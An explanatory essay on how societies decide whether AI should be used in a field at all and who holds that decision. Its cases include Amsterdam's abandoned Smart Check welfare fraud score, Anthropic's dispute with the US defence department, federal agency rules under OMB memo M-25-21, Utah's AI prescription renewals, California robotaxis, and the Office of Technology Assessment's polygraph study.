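# Deciding whether AI should be used in a field at all, and who decides

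## What does it mean to decide whether a technology should be used at all?

Most rules on artificial intelligence (AI) concern how organisations may use it, such as what data they may feed into a system, what tests they must run and what they must tell the people affected. A go/no-go decision comes earlier and determines whether a technology may be used for a given purpose at all. Societies have made such decisions about genetic tests, nuclear power and other technologies through parliaments, expert committees, temporary halts and sometimes groups of ordinary citizens. With AI, the choice usually arises within a field (or domain), an area of activity with its own purpose, institutions and affected people, such as policing or mental health care. The organisation that builds an AI system is the developer, and the one that puts it to use in the field is the deployer.

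### A fraud score in Amsterdam

Suppose the managers of a welfare office are considering an AI system that scores every applicant for suspected fraud. They can ask how to make the scores fair, and also whether to score applicants at all. Good work on fairness does not settle the second question, as Amsterdam found when it built such a system, called Smart Check.

Amsterdam began designing a model to assess welfare applicants in 2019, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. On the Dutch Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe their algorithms, the city said it wanted to reduce needless investigations of residents and keep benefits affordable. The model computed a risk score from 15 characteristics, including an applicant's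 assets and earlier benefit claims, but not gender, nationality or age. Its developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. When they ran the first version in May 2022, it wrongly flagged people of non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate of Western nationals. They then reweighted the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had an equal chance of being wrongly flagged. All of this work concerned how to build the model rather than whether the city should use one.

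In March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city to stop the experiment. Its members argued that the experiment was disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. Although the council had objected to using the scoring system at all, the developers responded by revising it. By the city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam, they removed variables that might discriminate and took more care with personal data, and the project went on.

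In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications, while a caseworker reviewed the same files. The city reported that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives. But the journalists, who obtained the model and data on how it had scored real applicants, reported that it flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at picking out the right ones. The journalists' account has more evidence that outsiders can check. Both the city and the journalists agree that the city could not rule out discrimination, which is why the project ended. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the city council endorsed his decision the following April.

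The city then went back to relying on caseworkers' judgement, though its own analysis found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the journalists that stopping was "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council replied that her group had always called the old process discriminatory too. Deciding whether to use a technology therefore also means judging the procedure it would replace. Anyone who refuses it needs to explain why that procedure, even with its faults, is preferable or easier to fix.

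In *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, published by the LPE Project in 2019, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale divided research on algorithmic accountability into two waves. First-wave researchers try to improve existing systems, for instance by making facial recognition work as well on minority faces as on others. Second-wave researchers ask whether anyone should use the systems at all, and who gets to govern them. Pasquale thought the two waves were largely complementary at the time but expected clashes, since first-wave researchers would see adding minority faces to a database as reform, while second-wave researchers would see it as "predatory inclusion."

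The Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022) is a long questionnaire for public bodies that are considering an algorithm. Staff discuss "Why?" before they reach data, design and use, and they have to explain why an algorithm might solve the problem better than a non-digital process would. Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) reported on fifteen trials of it in *FRAIA in action*. In their view, a finding of disproportionate harm to rights is a reason to revise or stop, but the absence of such a finding does not mean that the body should go ahead. Some organisations had begun the assessment without settling its purpose, and the researchers suggest asking beforehand, among other things, whether it will inform a go/no-go decision and who will make that decision. Public bodies can also use the successor version, Dialogic's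 *Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA)* (2026), to meet their duty under the EU's AI Act to assess effects on fundamental rights.

### The possible answers

An authority can allow a use outright, allow it on conditions, delay it, or refuse it. The conditions may be general, such as a rule that a human must review every score. They may also require case-by-case approval, where nobody may go ahead with a use until a named body has examined and allowed it.

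"Not yet" is a moratorium, a halt meant to be temporary, whether it rests on legislation, an industry agreement or custom. A ban is a legal prohibition with no planned end. The difference is the exit condition, meaning the date, finding or vote that is supposed to end a moratorium. If nobody has set one, the people bound by the halt can hardly tell whether it is a moratorium or a ban. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city of Amsterdam, blurred this distinction when he told journalists that perhaps it was not yet the time to use AI for this goal, but also said, "Niente, zero, nada. We're not going to do that anymore."

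Whoever decides whether to use a technology has to settle which use the decision covers, who has the authority to make it, and what would reopen it. In Amsterdam the use was narrow, the screening of applications for social assistance. It was less clear who had the authority to decide. The Participation Council could only advise, and the city council learned of the pilot in the month it was due to start, after years of development. The Green councillor Elisabeth IJmker felt that officials were informing the council when they should have asked for a vote. What would reopen the decision depends largely on the grounds for refusal. If the use was refused because nobody could exclude discrimination, a better model might reopen the case, and some of the staff did want another twelve months to refine theirs. But passing a bias test would not answer the objection that scoring every applicant to catch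 3% of them is disproportionate.

### Forbidding a technology and forbidding a use

A city that refuses to score welfare applicants for fraud can still use machine learning for other purposes. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but never apply. Canada's privacy commissioner made the same distinction about facial recognition in May 2019, testifying that a ban or moratorium is more likely to make sense for specific uses than for the technology as a whole, because even the police may have some uses that serve the public good (openparliament.ca, 2019).

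In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson explains why control tends to shift from technologies to their uses. When a technology can do good or harm depending on how it is used, a rule on the technology itself is hard to enact and may well restrict the wrong things. Parson adds that "AI", like "nanotechnology" and "synthetic biology", covers many different activities, so a rule written for the name may restrict harmless activities and miss harmful ones. But rules on use are harder to enforce, because users are many and scattered, and they more often affect personal liberties. Parson suggests the history of firearms control as a lesson in both problems.

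Pausing the development of AI models is also a different decision from admitting AI to a field. A pause binds developers and limits which new systems are built, but deployers can still use existing ones. Smart Check was a small model, of a type whose predictions people can follow fairly easily, and a halt to training larger models would not have affected it. A city can also refuse to score claimants while AI research continues elsewhere.

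### The Collingridge dilemma

Anyone deciding whether a technology should be used at all faces a problem of timing, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but change is hard because so many other technologies have grown up around the car.

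Collingridge expected forecasts to fail but did not give up on control. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes are found quickly and can be undone at little cost. He also wanted societies to keep several technical options open and to give a voice to people whom such decisions usually leave out. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, think the many writers who cite him neglect this side of his work. Croy objects that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without the forecasts that Collingridge ruled out. For example, no one in 1908 could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution.

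Croy also doubts that ignorance is ever that complete. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to foresee than those of the car in 1908. Parson draws a similar conclusion from forty years of environmental and safety regulation. He finds that new technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms, such as known pollutants, and that regulators have caught up with many of them. Cases are harder when the harm depends on how people and institutions respond to the technology.

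Amsterdam already had some evidence of the risks, even though a fraud score looks like one of the harder cases. The national government had used an algorithm in childcare benefits, in a scandal in which nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud. Amsterdam's pilot resembles what Collingridge recommended. It was limited, caseworkers reviewed the same applications, and the city could stop it after spending about €535,000, by its own rough estimate. But the city learned from the pilot by scoring real applicants, which the Participation Council had objected to.

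### Precaution and permissionless innovation

Two doctrines respond to the dilemma by saying who should bear the burden of proof. The precautionary principle favours action against a serious threat before the evidence is complete. Its standard wording, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), says that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Critics usually attack a stricter version, in which developers must prove an innovation harmless before anyone may use it. The best case for precaution is based on who gains and who loses. Parson observes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while the harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and collective. The people who gain will therefore press for adoption from the start,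 while those who stand to lose may not know it until there is an industry to defend the status quo. If regulators wait for proof of harm, it will come too late to be of much use, and some of the damage will be irreversible.

Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, defends the opposite default, under which people may experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and society deals with problems as they appear. His best argument is that people find out what a technology does by using it and making mistakes, so a rule that stops them using it also stops them learning. As he says in Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, planes, trains and cars were all risky at first, and strict precaution would have banned them before trial and error made them safer. It is also easy to overlook the better or cheaper services that never appear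 when a technology is refused. Thierer accepts that precaution may sometimes be right, provided a rigorous benefit-cost analysis supports it. His argument is most persuasive where the people who run the risk have chosen the product, so it is less persuasive for systems that score welfare applicants, who do not choose to be scored.

In the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), Thierer conceded that precaution comes in many versions and that neither side has a widely shared definition of technological harm. Assigning the burden of proof is of little use until someone defines the harm in question. Much of the Amsterdam dispute was about that definition. The city measured harm by how evenly wrongful investigations fell on different groups, while the Participation Council considered the scoring itself harmful.

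### Why many technologies are never decided on

Many technologies come into general use without anyone deciding whether they should be used at all. No legislature decided whether society should have smartphones; people just bought them. Each buyer weighs the advantages and disadvantages for themselves, so nobody accounts for the harms that fall on others or that emerge only after millions of people have bought one. AI can spread through a field in the same way, as one hospital or police force after another buys a system. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes a "pacing problem", in which legal institutions cannot keep up with technical change, and many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment.

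Even inside an organisation, the choice can go unnoticed. Some participants in the Dutch trials were unsure whether the technology they were using was an algorithm. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, point out that decisions to pursue an AI system may be implicit, and that researchers have mostly studied systems already in use. They reviewed the literature, an incident database and a survey of practitioners to learn why organisations drop AI systems or never build them. They found six kinds of reason, including ethical concerns, cost, technical trouble and legal worries, and in real cases organisations often acted for reasons other than ethics. The absence of AI from a field is therefore weak evidence that anyone there judged its use to be wrong.

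Governments that want to decide deliberately have tried technology assessment, an organised study by analysts of a technology's likely effects and the policy options, meant to inform those who decide. Parson says it has mostly drifted towards easier questions or mere procedure. Governments and researchers have also turned to citizens' panels, small groups of ordinary people, usually chosen partly by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and report. One type, the citizens' jury, has roughly 12 to 30 members and answers a set question over several days. In a consensus conference, the Danish form, lay members question experts in public and write a joint report. Public authorities usually convene citizens' assemblies, which are larger, often with 50 to 150 members.

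The organisers of any panel choose its question, evidence and witnesses, and this framing limits the answers the members can give. If Amsterdam had asked a citizens' jury which variables to leave out of the fraud score, the jurors might have written a careful report on fairness with no obvious place to say that the city should not score people at all.

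## Who decides today whether AI enters a field?

In Amsterdam an elected alderman stopped the fraud score, and the city council later endorsed his decision. Elsewhere it is often less clear who decides. A developer may refuse to sell its system for certain uses, or a buyer may decline to use it. A regulator may waive a law that blocks its use, or a state may overrule a city. Often no institution decides, because people just start using a general chatbot. There are recent American examples of each.

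### The developer: Anthropic and the defence department

Anthropic already allowed the US military to use its Claude models when the two came into dispute in 2026. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the defence department used Claude, through a contract with Palantir, in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", and the dispute was over those two uses.

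Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. MeriTalk reported that the label also prevents other contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts.

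Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued that control of military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", in a post quoted by CGTN (2026). The argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a military that accepted every supplier's conditions would have to plan around many different sets of private rules. Anthropic's lawyer replied at a hearing in May that if a model does not meet the government's needs, the government can choose not to buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). On that view, a company can choose what it sells without commanding anyone, and the government was wrong to punish it for its choice.

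The courts have disagreed, partly because they were reviewing two parallel designations. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one of them in March and ruled it unlawful in August. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that she found "unlawful retaliation". One of her reasons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), was that the department kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which makes it doubtful that the department feared sabotage.

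The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit handled the other designation, which rests on a 2018 procurement security law. It declined to pause the designation in April, and on 25 September it upheld the exclusion two to one. The majority held that the department had ample support for seeing a security risk in Claude's continued use. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress requires (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because that court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s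 Case Next?* (2026)).

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not keep AI out of surveillance or autonomous weapons. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* noted that the Pentagon remained free to find other contractors after Judge Lin's ruling in March. A developer can withhold its own product, but other developers may still supply theirs. If the designation survives, they will also know that refusing can cost them business with every defence contractor.

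### The buyer: federal agencies under M-25-21

For most other federal uses of AI, the agency that wants a system decides whether to deploy it. The rules are in memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems.

Its main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as people's rights, health, safety or access to services. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, forecasting crime, assessing the risk posed by asylum seekers, screening job applicants and detecting fraud against government services. The last of these would presumably cover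 Amsterdam's Smart Check. An official can rebut the presumption in writing, but the agency's chief AI officer can overrule that official.

Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Staff must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process and consider the effects of both using and not using AI. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. This approval is the closest thing in the memorandum to a go/no-go decision, and OMB wants officials at "the lowest appropriate level" to be able to give it. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, maintain suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer the people affected a human review and an appeal.

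The chief AI officer may waive any of these requirements for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer has certified them, though people should be able to opt out where possible.

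Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, after which they were supposed to stop any high-impact use that did not meet the minimum practices. They must also stop a use whose risks they cannot properly mitigate. But people harmed by a non-compliant system cannot rely on the memorandum in court, because it gives the public no rights. The chief AI officer, who grants the waivers, must also promote AI across the agency.

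Agencies reported more than 3,600 AI uses for 2025, 69% more than the year before, according to Brookings. They labelled 445 of them high-impact, and GovExec (2026) counted 215 of those at the Department of Veterans Affairs. More than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required risk information. The safeguards themselves may still have been in place, and agencies filed these inventories before the April deadline. However, FedScoop reported in January that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using Mobile Fortify in immigration work while still completing its impact assessment.

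Agencies can also avoid the duties by deciding that a system is not high-impact. They did this for 110 uses on the presumed list, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis. She thought it was much easier to tell whether AI plays any part in the decision.

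In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that most AI used to evaluate job applicants is not high-impact. It reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work supplies the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected, in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will strongly influence who gets the job. The argument for exemption also depends on agencies having enough staff to do the reviews. In October an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, according to Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026).

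The Department of Homeland Security published its updated inventory in July, months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that ICE had moved a licence plate tracking tool, operational since September 2025, back to "pilot". That status exempts the tool from the minimum practices. ICE had also deleted the entries on its safeguards. The border agency downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason.

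The department did end some uses. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated from one to five how likely immigrants awaiting a decision were to abscond. ICE did not tell the public why it stopped or what might lead it to start again, and Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings could only guess that the score had not helped as intended.

### The regulator: prescription renewals in Utah

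In January 2026 Utah became the first state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. Under an agreement with the company Doctronic, the system can refill a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply of a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed to a patient with a chronic condition such as diabetes or hypertension. It cannot renew pain medicines, ADHD drugs or injections. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system could act alone.

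State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah got around this through its AI policy law, which lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company and the relevant state agencies. The agreement relaxes specified legal requirements during a trial (JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*). Utah says it wants data from 12-month trials before it changes the law permanently.

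The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) stated in the agreement that it was not endorsing or approving Doctronic's use of AI, and that every law it had not expressly waived still applied. The disclaimer makes little practical difference to patients, because the system could not legally have renewed their prescriptions without the agreement. The pilot also relies on the federal Food and Drug Administration not intervening, and the agency has signalled that it does not plan to.

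The strongest objection came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026). In a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board complained that it had heard of the agreement only after the state had signed it. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), the board recommended suspending the pilot and argued that the board itself was best placed to assess it. The state replied the next day and did not suspend the pilot.

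In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Staff weighed the advantages of access against the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. This is a fair way to judge the AI, because doctors work with incomplete records too. But the comparison needs data on both the AI and doctors, and Doctronic offered little relevant evidence before the pilot. The company reported that its AI's treatment plans agreed with doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, whereas the pilot is about renewing drugs for chronic illness.

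The state meanwhile widened the experiment before any 12-month trial of prescription renewals had finished. By October, nine months after the first agreement, it had agreements with other companies, including Legion, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The supporters' best argument is the shortage of care. The Utah Department of Commerce estimated, in its explanation of the Legion agreement, that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural healthcare. The shortage is a reason to hold a trial, but it doesn't settle who should judge the results, and the office that will judge them also recruited the companies.

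### The state over the city: driverless taxis

Two state agencies regulate driverless cars in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for the cars, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses companies to carry passengers. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Cruise, then owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Alphabet, charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. The city's transport agencies had opposed the expansion, and so had its fire chief, whose crews had reported dozens of incidents in which the cars got in their way.

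San Francisco's supervisors vote on which surveillance technology the city's police may use, but they had no vote on driverless cars. John Reynolds, one of the three commissioners who voted in favour, had been a lawyer at Cruise. He acknowledged that the commission did not yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but said he believed in the technology's potential to make roads safer.

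On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented safety information. San Francisco's objections had not stopped Cruise, but the state agency that controlled its permits could stop it within a day. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension did not apply to Waymo, which kept expanding even though the city sued over its approval.

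Cities have kept asking for a say. A 2024 California bill that would have let them regulate driverless services failed. After a Waymo car killed a well-known neighbourhood cat in October 2025, the San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder called on the legislature to let voters in each county decide. California has made a smaller concession through a law that took effect in July 2026, which lets police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

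State control can also keep robotaxis out. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. Cities have a reasonable claim to decide, since their residents share the streets with the cars and their fire crews have to get past them. The argument for state control is that a car crosses city boundaries in minutes, and a different rule in each town might make any service impractical.

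### No one: chatbots in schools

A general chatbot needs no contract with a school or hospital. A pupil can ask it to write an essay, a doctor can describe a case to it, and a patient can ask it about symptoms, all on their own phones. The institution may write a policy later, after people have already started using the chatbot.

In many American schools, AI use seems to have spread before anyone with authority had considered it. RAND, a research organisation, reported in September 2025 that 54% of students and 53% of teachers of English, maths and science used AI for school, but only 45% of principals said that their school or district had any policy or guidance on it. In a Pew Research Center survey that autumn, one in ten teenagers said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Many teachers allow or encourage AI use, so not all of it goes against a school's wishes.

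Keeping AI out of a field is also difficult. New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision in May. The block never covered pupils' phones or home computers.

An institution that provides a chatbot has not thereby decided what people may do with it. An OMB official told FedScoop's audience that more than three quarters of large federal agencies had each deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. OMB's memo M-25-21 regulates particular uses, such as ranking job applicants. A manager who pastes two CVs into a chatbot and asks which is better has begun one of these uses, perhaps without noticing.

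### How the holders compare

| Who decides | Expertise | Accountability | Conflict of interest | Power to make a refusal stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | Knows its model well, the field less so | To owners and customers | Earns money from each use it allows | Covers its own product only |
| Buyer (federal agencies) | Knows the field, often relies on contractors for the AI | To OMB and Congress, through incomplete inventories | The officer who grants waivers also promotes AI | Covers one agency, which can reverse it |
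| Regulator (Utah's AI office) | Can call on the medical board but did not ask it first | To the governor and legislature | Runs the trials and judges them | Strong within the state, for as long as its waiver is needed |
| State over city (California) | State agencies know the cars, the city knows its streets | To voters across the state | One commissioner had worked for an applicant | Strong for the state, very weak for the city |
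| No one (chatbots in schools) | Each user judges alone | None | The user saves time, others may bear the errors | Almost none |

The people who know a field best rarely decide whether AI enters it. Utah's doctors and San Francisco's firefighters understood risks that the deciding bodies were less equipped to judge, but they could only object. They should not necessarily have had a veto, because doctors may have an interest in keeping renewals for themselves, and a fire chief has little reason to weigh the benefits of cheaper or safer transport. But Utah could easily have consulted its medical board before signing.

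Conflicts of interest mostly favour adoption. A developer earns money when people use its system, a chief AI officer has to promote AI, and a state office that has recruited companies for a trial will not want the trial to fail. Anthropic is an exception, because it refused at a cost to its business. But the public can hardly rely on such refusals, since a new chief executive or a worse financial year could end them.

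A refusal works only if it binds the people who could otherwise get around it. If one supplier refuses, the defence department can turn to another, and a pupil can get around a school's refusal by using a phone. Among these cases, the Department of Motor Vehicles had the most effective power to refuse, because Cruise could not lawfully run driverless cars without its permit, but the suspension applied to only one company. To keep AI out of a whole field, a legislature would have to ban its use by everyone in that field, as some have done.

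## What did technology assessment offices contribute to such decisions?

A legislature deciding whether to allow a technology needs to know what it does, but the people who know most about it often want it adopted. Members of the US Congress complained of this in the 1960s, when they voted on space and weapons programmes largely on the word of the officials and scientists who would run them. Congress responded in 1972 by creating the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it stopped funding in 1995. The OTA's staff studied technologies and set out policy options, but had no power to decide anything. Several European parliaments have had similar offices, many of which still exist.

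### An office that would not make policy

In the late 1960s, Congress and the executive branch disagreed over two expensive projects, a supersonic airliner and an anti-ballistic missile system, and members of Congress suspected that the government's experts were giving them slanted advice. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues that Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) more because it wanted independent advice than because of the environmental worries of the time. Emilio Daddario, the Connecticut Democrat who introduced the bill in 1970, shared both concerns. He wanted Congress to learn when to apply a technology and when not to, and he hoped the office would give early warning of harm.

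Daddario's opponents suspected that he planned to regulate technology. The economist Larry Ruff testified that societies are too complex for any committee to work out a technology's effects, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. Other critics spoke of "technology arrestment". Daddario replied that the office would only supply information, and when the House debated the bill in 1972, its supporters promised that the office would make neither policy nor recommendations. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, still objected that the president would appoint too many of its board members, and he persuaded the House to fill the board with members of Congress. Earlier bills would have given members of the public seats on the board, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the final act gave them only an advisory council.

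### From request to report

An OTA study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, who could act alone or for the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's board could also start one, as could its director after consulting the board. Other members of Congress had to persuade a chair. Six senators and six representatives sat on the board, half from each party, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* explains.

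Staff at Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked out the scope of each study with outside contractors and a panel of experts and interest groups. They gathered evidence, drafted a report and sent it to outside reviewers. The finished report, often 100 to 300 pages long, set out the options open to Congress without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, defended this restraint, arguing that many members want a trustworthy account of their choices but don't want to be told what to do. OTA produced about 750 reports and papers, with a staff that Congress capped at 143 in the office's last decade. Because the work was so thorough, a full report could take 18 months or more.

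Congress tightly controlled the choice of topics. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chair, wanted the first study, on generic drugs, for his subcommittee, and the board approved it without waiting for the advisory council to meet. The council's chairman resigned in 1975. Russell Peterson, who followed Daddario as director, drew up his own list of priorities and left after about a year. The next director, John Gibbons, surveyed the committees every year on their needs and stayed for 14 years.

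### The lie detector study

One OTA study, on the polygraph, bore directly on whether to adopt a technology. A polygraph, or lie detector, records a person's breathing, blood pressure and skin response during questioning, and an examiner then infers whether the answers are true. In March 1983 President Reagan issued a directive that let federal agencies order employees to take the test in leak investigations and punish those who refused. The defence department also wanted to use it to screen people before they received access to certain classified information and at irregular intervals afterwards. Its new rules would have covered about 2.4 million employees with security clearances and 1.3 million employees of contractors.

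Brooks, who by then chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, and Frank Horton, its senior Republican, had already asked OTA in February to review the science. They asked only whether the test was valid, meaning whether it could tell truth from deception, not whether it was useful, ethical, constitutional or an invasion of privacy. In July Brooks obtained an amendment to a defence bill that stopped the department from changing its polygraph rules until 15 April 1984. The moratorium gave Congress time to hear the findings.

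Staff at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed the research and published their findings as *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983). They found 24 studies of criminal investigations that met minimum scientific standards, 10 in the field and 14 in simulations. In the field studies, examiners correctly identified 86% of guilty people and 76% of innocent people on average, but the figure for innocent people ranged from 12.5% to 94%. OTA concluded that the test did better than chance in such investigations, with error rates that could be significant. For screening employees, the staff found only four relevant studies, and none established that the test worked for what the administration proposed.

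They also explained why screening would produce many false accusations even if the test were very accurate. Suppose one of 1,000 employees is leaking secrets and the test is 99% accurate. It will probably catch the leaker but also flag about ten innocent people. If 50 of the 1,000 are guilty and the test is 95% accurate, about half of those it flags will be innocent. The figures were hypothetical, and agencies could check a result against other evidence before acting on it. But the problem arises whenever an organisation screens many people for something rare, as Amsterdam did with welfare fraud.

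Gibbons presented the findings at a hearing on 19 October, less than nine months after the request. He left the policy decision to the committee, which decided the next month that the administration should not implement its plans. The committee's report, *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983), also dealt with a separate plan to vet officials' writings. Six Republicans dissented from the report. Congress later restricted the defence department's polygraph screening but did not end it.

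Congress was tougher on private employers. In 1987 the House passed a ban on polygraph tests that exempted two industries. The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources preferred to treat types of test differently, and its report, *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), explained why. About 70% of employers' tests were on job applicants and another 15% were random tests of employees, and the committee found no scientific evidence that either kind was reliable. The remaining 15% concerned specific incidents such as a theft, where there was some evidence of validity. The committee proposed to ban the first two kinds and allow the third under strict conditions. It had also seen no evidence that businesses lost more to dishonest employees in states that already banned the test. The act became law in June 1988 and, according to Cross's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1989),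 eliminated 85% of the tests then given.

OTA had drawn the same line between screening and specific investigations five years earlier. It is hard to say how much credit OTA deserves, because unions had lobbied for a ban for years and the Senate committee also heard from doctors, employers and polygraph examiners. OTA's doubts had concerned screening by the government, but the act exempted federal, state and local governments because the senators reasoned that the Constitution already protected public employees. The National Security Agency told OTA that it valued what people admitted during the interview more than any verdict of truth or deception. Evidence about whether the polygraph detects lies does not settle whether an agency should use it to obtain admissions. That depends more on whether pressuring employees in this way is acceptable, which Brooks had not asked OTA to consider.

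### Knowledge, opinion and decisions

An assessment can change what legislators know, what they think of a technology, or what they decide. In the polygraph case, the effect on knowledge is easy to trace, since the House Committee on Government Operations repeated OTA's arithmetic at length. OTA probably did not change the committee's opinion, because the committee had already concluded in 1965 and 1976 that the science did not support the polygraph. OTA mainly gave it more precise grounds for that conclusion.

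OTA had less success with the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 it published a study that cast doubt on whether such a defence could work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality controls in general but accused some OTA staff of setting out to discredit the programme. Gibbons asked three outside analysts to review the study, and they told him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence too. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms was still calling OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". The parties had already taken sides on missile defence, and the study seems to have done more to harden opinions of OTA than to change opinions of the technology.

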